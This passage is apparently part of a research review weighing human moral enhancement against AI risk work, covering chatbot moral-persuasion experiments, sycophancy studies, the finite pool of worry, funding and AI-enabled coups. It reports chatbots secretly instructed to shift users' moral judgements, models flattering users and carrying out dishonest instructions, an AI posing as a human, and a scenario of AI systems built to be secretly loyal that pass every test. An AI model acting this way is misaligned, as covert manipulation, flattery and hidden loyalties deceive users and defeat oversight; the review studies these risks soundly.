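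This meets more of a funder's requirements than any of the drug experiments. It changed conduct, the change lasted, and hardly anyone would dispute that fewer robberies are an improvement. It also reached people who were actually dangerous. The outcomes were mostly self-reported, although the researchers did some checks on the men's honesty. It is less clear that the method would work on someone planning mass murder, who may already have plenty of self-control.

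### An ethics class and a lunch bill

The best test of ethics teaching tracked students' food choices in the cafeteria. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students at an American university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one article and attended a 50-minute discussion, with an optional video. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

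The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% in the other group. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the follow-up study, found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, in new classes.

Another trial suggests that such changes can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues had a speaker tell students about meat, the climate and health, and reported in 2023 that those who heard the talk bought about 9% fewer meals with meat over the next three years.

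These results may not conflict with the finding that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues. The professors had heard the arguments long before anyone measured their conduct, while many of the students were hearing them for the first time. The class also dealt with one specific choice that the students would face at their next meal. Nobody knows which part of the class worked, but it could have been the argument, the facts about farms, or seeing classmates take the subject seriously.

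A university could repeat this class very cheaply. But most students who heard the arguments kept buying meat, and a habit as visible and simple as buying lunch is easier to influence than loyalty to one's country in a war.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used two versions of a chatbot as moral teachers. One version reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing innocent people, and the other from consequences for everyone's welfare.

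First, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered a third time without help. The conversations were short, with 6,106 messages exchanged, averaging about 49 per person and between two and three per dilemma.

A person who refuses to kill one to save five may feel strongly about the rule against harm or care little about the outcome. A single dilemma cannot separate these tendencies, so the researchers compared dilemmas in which a harmful act would do the most good overall with dilemmas in which it would not. Let *U* be the chance that a person decides by the outcome, and *D* the chance that she follows the rule against harm if she does not decide by the outcome. When the harm does the most good, she rejects it with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. When it does not,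 both tendencies lead her to reject it, so the probability is *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

Suppose she rejects 50% of the harmful acts that would do the most good and 90% of those that would not. Then *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and *D* is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. She cares somewhat about outcomes but feels the rule strongly.

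Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on following rules than people who had talked to the other chatbot (*d* = 0.90, where *d* is the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). The other group scored higher on caring about outcomes (*d* = 0.98). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 puts the average member of the higher group above about 82% of the lower group. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 for rules and 0.73 for outcomes, which correspond to about 70% and 77%.

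These figures compare the two chatbots with each other, since everyone in this experiment talked to one of them. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised people's tendency to follow rules by *d* = 0.77, and the outcome-based one raised their concern for outcomes by *d* = 0.67.

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of the effect as a sign that people had deeply internalised the principles. That goes further than the evidence, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas and participants may simply have remembered their earlier decisions. New dilemmas would have been a better test.

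The second experiment also asked people how they would vote on 11 proposed policies. By strengthening people's attachment to moral rules, the rule-based chatbot appeared to make them less willing to vote for each of them, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and harsher interrogation of suspected terrorists. Almost everybody would welcome some of these changes and regret others. The estimates rest on a statistical model of how the change in moral attachment led to the change in stated voting intentions, and they do not show how anyone would actually vote.

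### A chatbot that argued both ways

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the same chatbot argue for stricter judgements in some conversations and more lenient ones in others. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight short stories of wrongdoing from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler.

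After rating a story, each person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the story again. For four of the stories, they discussed the story, and the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four stories, they discussed neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats.

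| Ratings | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers only the 26 people who gave some low ratings and returned for the follow-up. The other two rows cover all 47 who returned.

Choosing the direction from the first rating creates a problem called regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled opinion plus passing influences, such as her mood or how she read the story. Very high ratings are more likely to have been raised by these influences, which will probably be gone next time. High ratings therefore tend to fall and low ones to rise, even if nobody says anything to the person in between. The chatbot always pushed in the direction the rating was likely to move anyway.

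The expected second rating is

average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings, assuming that their average and spread stay the same. If the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.75, a first rating of 7.5 leads to an expected second rating of 7.0. That is about the size of the fall that Teng and colleagues found right after the conversations about leniency. The flat average in the neutral condition does not rule this out, because high ratings could fall and low ones rise without changing the average.

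Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting the neutral ratings into those above 5 and those below. Neither set changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was real.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell too (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. High ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted, but these changes would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, and it is unclear how much of it remained. For low ratings, the corresponding comparison included very few people and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

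In a better design, the researchers would randomly choose which direction the chatbot argues for each story. It would then sometimes argue that a high rating should be even higher, and regression to the mean would move ratings away from its position as often as toward it.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, although people can notice such an attempt and still like the speaker. The persuasive chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, so changing their judgement did not reliably change the response they favoured.

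### Discussion partners, flatterers and accomplices

A chatbot that isn't instructed to change anyone's conclusion may have quite different effects. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2026), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 students discuss in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups the third member was an AI system posing as a person, which tended either to be supportive and seek agreement or to be sceptical and raise objections.

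Students with the supportive AI partner gave reasons for their claims, or stated the limits of those claims, more often than students in all-human groups, averaging 0.86 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sceptical partner made no difference to this score. Groups with an AI member also kept closer to the subject. Overall, 20.5% of the students changed their decision about the car, with no significant difference between the kinds of group.

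The result is mildly encouraging for Lara's idea of a Socratic assistant, because a machine improved the discussion without dictating the outcome. The groups are hard to compare exactly, since those with an AI member had two students sharing the conversation instead of three. The students also did not know they were talking to a machine, and a moral aid should not depend on that deception.

Commercial chatbots have an incentive to please their users. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these replies higher and were more inclined to use the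 chatbot again. The experiments measured intentions rather than behavior, but they suggest that a company competing for users could unintentionally make people a little less decent.

Machines can make people behave worse without changing their moral opinions. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die, so lying could earn them more. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them and instructed it by setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% were honest. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. The language models tested also carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did.

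These people presumably still thought lying was wrong. Similarly, a debt collector might hesitate to deceive a widow himself, but tell an AI agent to "maximise recoveries" and not ask how. The tasks people can hand over to machines may affect their conduct more than any ethical advice the machines give them.

### When a changed view is a better one

Conversation with a chatbot can clearly change people's moral judgements, but the size of the effect does not show whether those judgements improved. In the experiment with two chatbots, one made people more likely to approve of harming someone for the greater good and the other made them less likely to. If a dilemma has a single right answer, one of the chatbots was pushing its users away from it, even though the statistics look equally impressive for both.

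The chatbot that argued both ways is slightly easier to defend, although its instructions made no reference to which rating was right. If the right rating for the manager who promotes his relative were 6, moving one person from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4 would bring both closer to it. But if it were 9, the move from 8 to 7 would make the first person's judgement less accurate.

A funder can recognise some moral improvements without settling which moral theory is right. If a man thinks a minority group is dangerous because he believes a false crime statistic, correcting the statistic improves his judgement on almost any theory. Resolving a contradiction between two of his beliefs does too, provided he gives up the worse one. A professor who thinks she should eat less meat comes closer to her own standard if she orders fewer steaks. Nearly everyone agrees that less robbery and less cheating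 are better, so researchers can measure those without choosing between theories based on rules and theories based on consequences.

Another possibility is to trust the machine's judgement, if it is good enough. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that it is better than earlier tests suggested. Those tests marked AI systems' essays about moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and the best systems in Zhu and Lazar's comparison scored about 70%. Zhu and Lazar asked the systems to write their own checklists. For 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading systems covered 84 to 89% of the points in the philosophers' lists, and models in general also raised many relevant points the philosophers had left out.

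This shows that AI systems can identify what is relevant to a moral decision, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh those points well. Much smaller and weaker models covered 81 to 86% of the philosophers' points, so the task may be too easy to test for good judgement. (Another AI system decided whether the points matched.) Zhu and Lazar also cite work in which irrelevant emotional details changed AI systems' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A user who deferred to such a system would repeat these errors.

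An AI system could still help the official notice something she had missed, such as the cost of the uniform to poor families, even if it was bad at judging how much that cost should count. To find out whether this improved her decisions, researchers would have to look at what she bought, much as Schwitzgebel and his colleagues looked at receipts.

### How long each method would take

Even a method that works may arrive too late. The times below are rough estimates of when each method could affect a large share of adults, if someone funds it.

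| Method | What has to happen first | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Trials showing that a design improves conduct | 2 to 5 years |
| Therapy for high-risk people | Training of therapists, city by city | 5 to 15 years for those people |
| Teaching in schools | New lessons, then pupils growing up | 15 to 40 years |
| Existing drugs | Long trials in healthy people and new laws | 10 to 20 years |
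| New drugs | Discovery as well as trials and laws | 20 years or more |
| Genetic change | Safe methods, then generations of births | 50 to 100 years |

Drugs meant to make people kinder face an unusual legal obstacle, because regulators approve medicines to treat illnesses and selfishness is not an illness. A company that wanted to sell such a drug to healthy people would also have to persuade them to accept side effects for the benefit of others.

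Genetic change is the slowest method because it can affect only people not yet born. Many genes with tiny effects probably influence traits such as altruism, so finding a useful and safe change could take decades. If it took until 2045 and one in ten parents worldwide then used it, about 13 million of the roughly 130 million children born each year would be modified. In 2075, the modified adults would be aged 18 to 30 and number about 160 million, or roughly 2% of the world's adults. Few national leaders are that young, so unmodified people would lead most governments for decades longer.

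Forecasts of when machines will surpass people range from 2027 to the second half of the century. If the earliest forecasts are right, neither drugs nor schools could make much difference in time. If the machines arrive in 2050, schools have a real chance of making a difference, because a pupil who is ten in 2030 will be 30 by then. Drugs might also be ready, but hardly anyone with modified genes would be old enough to vote.

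Chatbots are the only method that could reach much of the world within a few years. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, and its maker could change how it talks to all of them with one update. A harmful change would spread just as fast, and companies have a reason to make one because users like flattery. A careful trial would need to follow people's conduct for at least a year, so it would take two or three years with planning and analysis. That is too slow if powerful machines arrive in 2027, but if they arrive in 2050, there would be about twenty years to use the trial's findings.

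## Does concern with superintelligence draw effort away from moral improvement?

Critics of the fascination with superintelligence think it causes some of the neglect of moral improvement, and if schools need twenty years to change a generation, every year of neglect matters. The fascination could divert public attention, money or skilled people, and it can divert one without the others. Someone who spends an evening reading about killer robots gives the subject attention but no money, while an investor can put a billion dollars into an AI company that most people have never heard of. Evidence that the public still cares about other problems therefore doesn't show that donors still fund work on them or that graduates still do it.

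### The case that a vivid threat gets too much worry

The psychologist Elke Weber has suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for the rest. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that superintelligence attracts more than its share of worry because it has charisma, a term the sociologist Max Weber applied to people whom others credit with superhuman powers. Conservationists face a similar problem because the public loves the Siberian tiger but ignores the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, likewise attracts more attention than less charismatic extinction threats.

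Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of a change in worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate damage is growing faster than expected. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them evidence. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus brings down civilisation, was an extrinsic cause when it led people to ask whether the fungus could infect humans. A paper documenting infections in mice would have been an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but they think films explain part of the increase.

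*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, offers some support. One scholar in the arts and humanities remarked that the books of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

An extrinsic cause can also bring worry closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça give the example of *The Day After Tomorrow*, which made people care more about the real problem of climate change, even though no climate scientist takes the film's sudden ice age seriously. So even if films have increased the fear of superintelligence, that fear may not be excessive. Showing that it is would require an estimate of the danger, which Agar and Vilaça say they do not offer. Their paper also predates the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which was an intrinsic reason for more worry,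 although the agents involved were nothing like Skynet.

The neglected problem in Agar and Vilaça's paper is climate change. Moral enhancement differs because it is a remedy, and people don't worry about remedies the way they worry about floods. The failings it would treat, such as indifference to strangers, are as old as humanity and hard to dramatize in a disaster film. *A Clockwork Orange*, the best-known film about a treatment for wickedness, presents the treatment as a horror. Agar and Vilaça's argument could explain why moral enhancement gets little attention, but they don't try to show that it would get more if people stopped thinking about Skynet.

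### Whether worry runs out

The Covid pandemic let researchers test whether people have a finite pool of worry, because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. If the pool is finite, people should have become less worried about other dangers, including climate change.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, fell by an average of only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose Covid.

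But people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Covid tweets explain little of this drop if they replaced tweets on all other subjects equally. Only about 1.5% of tweets contained the word "covid", which would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. Lockdowns may explain some of the drop, since they stopped the marches that people had been tweeting about. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% in spring 2020. It recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

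*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As Covid took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Elke Weber herself is a co-author. The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports the same result for terrorism. This is useful because people might have kept worrying about the climate during the pandemic only if they saw the two as connected, and they are less likely to see such a connection with terrorism.

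*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyses a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. The finite pool hypothesis predicts the opposite pattern, and war might be expected to reduce other worries more than a virus would. However, a single survey cannot show that the war caused the difference, and anxious people may simply give high answers to both questions.

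Some studies do support the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite research suggesting that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. They also cite an experiment in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies.

There is much better evidence for a limited pool of attention than for a limited pool of worry. Agar and Vilaça's argument is still reasonable, because a minister can think a problem is serious and never act on it. Lasting worry may partly protect a cause from neglect. In *Credible Threat*, a study of attitudes to Covid and climate change, people who saw a greater threat were also more willing for the government to pay for research to reduce it. Moral enhancement can't count on this protection, because few people worried about moral decline are likely to think of research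 as the answer.

### Fear of catastrophe and other concerns about AI

The most direct experiments on distraction concern a dispute within AI. Critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, quotes the call in a *Nature* editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

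Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings of AI's immediate harms, compared with the control group.

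| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 3,000 in the US and UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first figure, an increase in concern, was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The headlines did, as intended, raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

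Reading five headlines once is very different from reading them every week for years. Rating scales also let people give every problem a high score, whereas a government has to choose which to prioritize. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

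A 2023 review by Grunewald looked for real-world evidence that concern about AI extinction distracts from AI's present harms. That spring, the release of GPT-4 and two open letters had brought extinction into the news. Google searches suggest that interest in most present harms, and in the people who campaign against them, held steady or grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group so far. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Grunewald also found some evidence of distraction. In his statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in AI and copyright, and most of the discussion of risk at Britain's AI summit that November was about extreme dangers. The comparison is uncertain because ChatGPT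 had increased interest in everything about AI, so present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and conclude that it is largely unsupported. They doubt, for example, that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing prejudice from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

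Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why attention to either field could help or hurt the other. If the two fields share a fixed amount of attention, one can gain only what the other loses. But news about AI safety could also convince people that AI's effects on society matter in general, and some of the extra attention would go to AI ethics. He cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety gave more support to tackling problems in AI ethics.

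Moral enhancement is not closely related to AI safety or AI ethics, so it might not benefit from interest spilling over between them. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 pages a year on AI safety, 100 on AI ethics and 100 on education and character. The next year it prints 150 on safety and 120 on ethics. Häggström would be right that ethics had gained from the interest in safety. But if the paper is no longer than before, the extra 70 pages replaced other coverage, which may have included some on education and character. Hoes and Gilardi's published results and Grunewald's review compare one concern about AI with another, so they could not show this loss. A better test for moral enhancement would be to show people the catastrophe headlines and then ask them to divide a fixed sum among AI safety, moral education and several other causes.

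Häggström also noticed that people in AI ethics often ask those in AI safety to be quiet, but he found few examples of the reverse. He admits that he sympathizes mostly with AI safety. He thinks the more important question is whether the danger is real, because attention to it is wasted only if it is imaginary. The same reasoning applies to critics who would rather improve people. If superintelligence could kill everyone, preventing that might justify some neglect of moral education.

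AI experts do not seem to be obsessed with machines taking over. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked from a list of 24 risks the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. Both are largely dangers from what people might do with AI, so thinking about AI risk can remind people of human failings as well as distract from them.

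### What the money for AI capability work could have bought

Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, almost eight times the 2022 total. Spending on AI has grown greatly since. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI received about $50 million in 2020. Even if that funding had grown tenfold by 2023, it would have equaled only about 2% of the investment in generative AI.

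Nobody seems to track total spending on moral improvement, and any total would depend heavily on what it included. The world spends roughly $5 trillion a year on education. If schools and universities spent 1% of that on moral teaching, that would be $50 billion, twice the 2023 investment in generative AI. Research into which teaching methods work gets far less. The John Templeton Foundation, a major American funder of research on character, gave Wake Forest University about $3.7 million for its multi-year Character Project. One percent of the 2023 investment in generative AI would have paid for nearly 70 such projects.

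This is hard to rebut as a criticism of what society values. It is surely strange to spend so much more on making machines cleverer than on finding out how to make people kinder. Haselager and Mecacci's objection to the commercial race is strong on this point.

Most of the money going into the AI race would not go to moral improvement if the race ended. Investors fund AI companies because they expect a profit, which moral education doesn't offer them. If they lost interest in AI, most would probably invest in other businesses. A government could redirect some of the money to moral education by taxing AI companies or diverting its subsidies for data centres.

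The charge that concern with superintelligence distracts from moral improvement is strongest when applied to how AI companies use their staff and existing models. Research on flattering chatbots suggests that these choices have a large effect on users' morals, and companies can change them quickly. Engineers are easier to redirect than investors, since a company could move ten engineers from making its chatbot more capable to testing whether it makes users more honest, and still have a product to sell.

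### Whether improving people would make AI risk work unnecessary

Someone might argue that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or foolish, so a foundation that improved people would deal with AI as well and need not study rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In their version, AI poses an existential risk only because of human frailty, so reducing frailty would reduce the risk. Since there are other good reasons to reduce frailty, the argument concludes that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover.

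They object that the last step doesn't follow, because society could do both. Finding out which frailties matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen. They also doubt that frailty is always necessary, since several research teams might each behave sensibly and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too, but then every accident with any technology is due to frailty, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finally, people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough, and with a superintelligence they might get only one chance.

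Using the argument to support moral enhancement faces a further problem, because it also gives a reason to fund some AI risk work rather than drop it. Swoboda and colleagues count ignorance, poor reasoning and forgetfulness as frailties, along with vices. The debt charity's staff trained their helpline badly out of ignorance rather than unkindness. Research on how to train and check AI systems is a way to overcome that ignorance.

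### Who pays for AI risk work, and who does it

Diversion is more plausible in philanthropy, where donors don't need a profit and can choose between very different causes. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has funded work on AI risk, malaria and farm animal welfare. Such a donor could spend its next million dollars on research into moral improvement instead of AI risk.

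Even a small diversion of money could matter to such a small field. If donors spent $500 million a year on AI risk and would otherwise have given 1% of it to research on moral improvement, the field would be losing $5 million a year, more than the entire grant for the Character Project. But ending all $500 million of AI risk work would recover only that $5 million for moral improvement. Supporters of moral enhancement would do better to ask for the $5 million directly and show what it could achieve.

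People are harder to move between causes than money. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, and the researcher Stephen McAleese put the number working on AI safety at about 1,100 in 2025. Many of them are programmers and mathematicians, who would need years of training to run a trial of therapy for violent men. Students can change direction more easily, and a gifted student who joins an AI safety group at 19 might otherwise have become a psychologist. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse", in which critics complained that believers in this danger obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others.

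Philosophers can switch even more easily, and some have. Bostrom and Savulescu edited a book on human enhancement in 2009, before Bostrom became famous for his work on superintelligence. Vilaça and Lavazza wrote together about human enhancement in 2022 and about AI successors in 2024. These examples don't show that AI has drawn effort away from the field, because researchers often change subjects. AI has also given the field new work, as Savulescu turned to artificial moral advisers and researchers recently ran experiments on chatbots and moral judgement.

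Vinding makes the most careful version of the complaint in his reply to Gloor. He doubts that altruists who concentrate on AI have thought hard enough about what they could achieve by working on something else. He accepts that AI poses serious risks but wants people to keep them in proportion to other risks, including many that nobody has thought of yet. He would like to see more basic research on how to choose a cause before people commit to one.

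Vinding also questions the idea that altruists should concentrate on the worst futures. Gloor fears that a rogue AI could spread through space and cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Vinding replies that humans could do the same, for example if the United States and China carried their rivalry beyond Earth, which he considers much more likely. He thinks an action that would make many fairly bad futures somewhat better could do more good than one that helps only in a few terrible ones.

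Suppose there is a 2% chance of a future in which a rogue AI causes 1,000 units of harm and a 60% chance of one in which badly behaved humans cause 100, and that a grant could remove a thousandth of the harm in either. A grant for AI risk would then prevent 0.02 units on average (2% × 1,000 × 0.001). A grant for better human values would prevent 0.06, three times as much, although the future it deals with is only a tenth as bad.

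The result depends on guesses about the chance of the rogue AI and the share of the harm that the grant for human values could remove. If the chance were above 6%, the grant for AI risk would be better. Even at 2%, the grant for AI risk would be better if the grant for human values could remove only a five-thousandth of the harm, which would prevent 0.012 units. Vinding gives reasons to think a takeover by a single system is extremely unlikely, but he gives much less evidence that anyone knows how to improve the values of large populations.

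His argument gives donors good reason to compare AI risk with other causes before they commit, and students good reason to do the same before they choose a career. It gives them no reason to think that AI risk work is generally a waste. A donor who makes the comparison and still chooses AI risk has not been distracted, even if her choice turns out to be wrong.

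## Must moral improvement come before powerful AI?

A donor can give most of her money to AI risk work and still think that some moral improvement must come before powerful AI. The main reason for this order is that much safety research is meant to make machines do what their operators want, and the operators may want the wrong things.

### What an obedient machine leaves undecided

A morally aligned agent could not be completely obedient. For example, it would refuse to help a debt collector frighten a widow into paying, whereas an agent with perfect intent alignment would help.

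The two kinds of alignment can differ even when everyone means well. Suppose a health minister tells a powerful system to save as many lives as possible with her budget. It stops paying for expensive treatments for rare diseases, because the same money saves more people elsewhere. If she had told it to help the sickest first, more people would have died. She could sincerely give either instruction, and the system can't work out which one she ought to have given just by obeying her. Normally patients would complain and she could change the instruction, but a system that reorganised every hospital within a week might leave her little chance to do so.

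*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), recommends aligning AI with society before aligning it with individuals' intentions. It argues that a powerful system aligned with society could hold back systems that obey only their owners, while solving intent alignment first would make the social problem harder. A reader on LessWrong objected that sufficiently strong intent alignment would already protect society, because everyone's requests carry an unspoken condition not to disrupt the social order. This holds for someone who asks a machine to get him to the airport quickly and doesn't want it to run anyone over, but not for someone who wants to overthrow the government.

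Developers could instead try to give the machine good values of its own. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) thinks this would help even if humans stayed in control, because leaders will rely on AI for advice. A president, for example, is better off with advisers of good character than with yes-men. But a machine that acts on its own moral views may resist correction when those views are wrong. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues that avoiding large-scale harm should take precedence where making AI safe conflicts with making it moral.

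MacAskill wants machines to be uncertain about ethics and to have a good method for thinking about it. A machine with a somewhat faulty method might correct it, whereas a machine with a somewhat faulty moral view would probably protect that view. He doubts that companies will build such machines, because they want predictable answers that avoid controversy.

### Seizing power with AI

The most serious misuse of an obedient system would be using it to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Machines that could do all these jobs would remove that check, and a leader who controlled them would need hardly any human supporters.

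The machines' loyalty could be open, as when a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots obey his orders, or it could be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has automated most of its research and tells his AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation builds its successors the same way. Years later the army buys robots that run on the company's systems. They pass every test, then follow the company head's orders on the day of the coup. Intent alignment hasn't failed here, since the machines do exactly what he wants.

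A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into the army's computers. They might not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI far beyond the systems of 2025. They call the risk "alarmingly high" but make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, so their evidence is mostly about the opportunity to do so. Their argument still changes whose morals matter most. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd protects it even if his general has no conscience. If robots replace the soldiers, the crowd's safety depends much more on the general's conscience.

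Spreading the technology widely would reduce this danger but increase another. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption as systems with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos become common. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely but give powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical computers.

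### A ban until ethics catches up

Some people conclude that nobody should build powerful AI until humanity has made much more progress in ethics. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system with perfect intent alignment would pursue whatever goals its operators gave it.
2. People's ultimate goals conflict, and nobody knows which goals are right.
3. The more powerful the system, the more harm even a small moral mistake in its goals would do.
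4. So nobody should give goals to powerful AI yet, which means that nobody should build it.

They propose a binding worldwide moratorium, followed by a long period of moral inquiry, before anyone decides whether to go ahead.

Step 2 is true of complete moral theories, but people know a good deal about ethics without one. Almost everyone can see that an AI system should not exterminate a minority. Operators could also choose modest goals, such as finding a malaria vaccine, and leave other decisions to elected governments.

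Step 3 is most convincing when one group controls the system and nobody can undo its mistakes. A bad tax law, by contrast, does limited harm in a country that can repeal it. The argument therefore supports a ban on giving anyone irreversible power more strongly than a ban on all powerful AI. But the two bans might be hard to separate in practice if whoever built the most capable system could easily take control.

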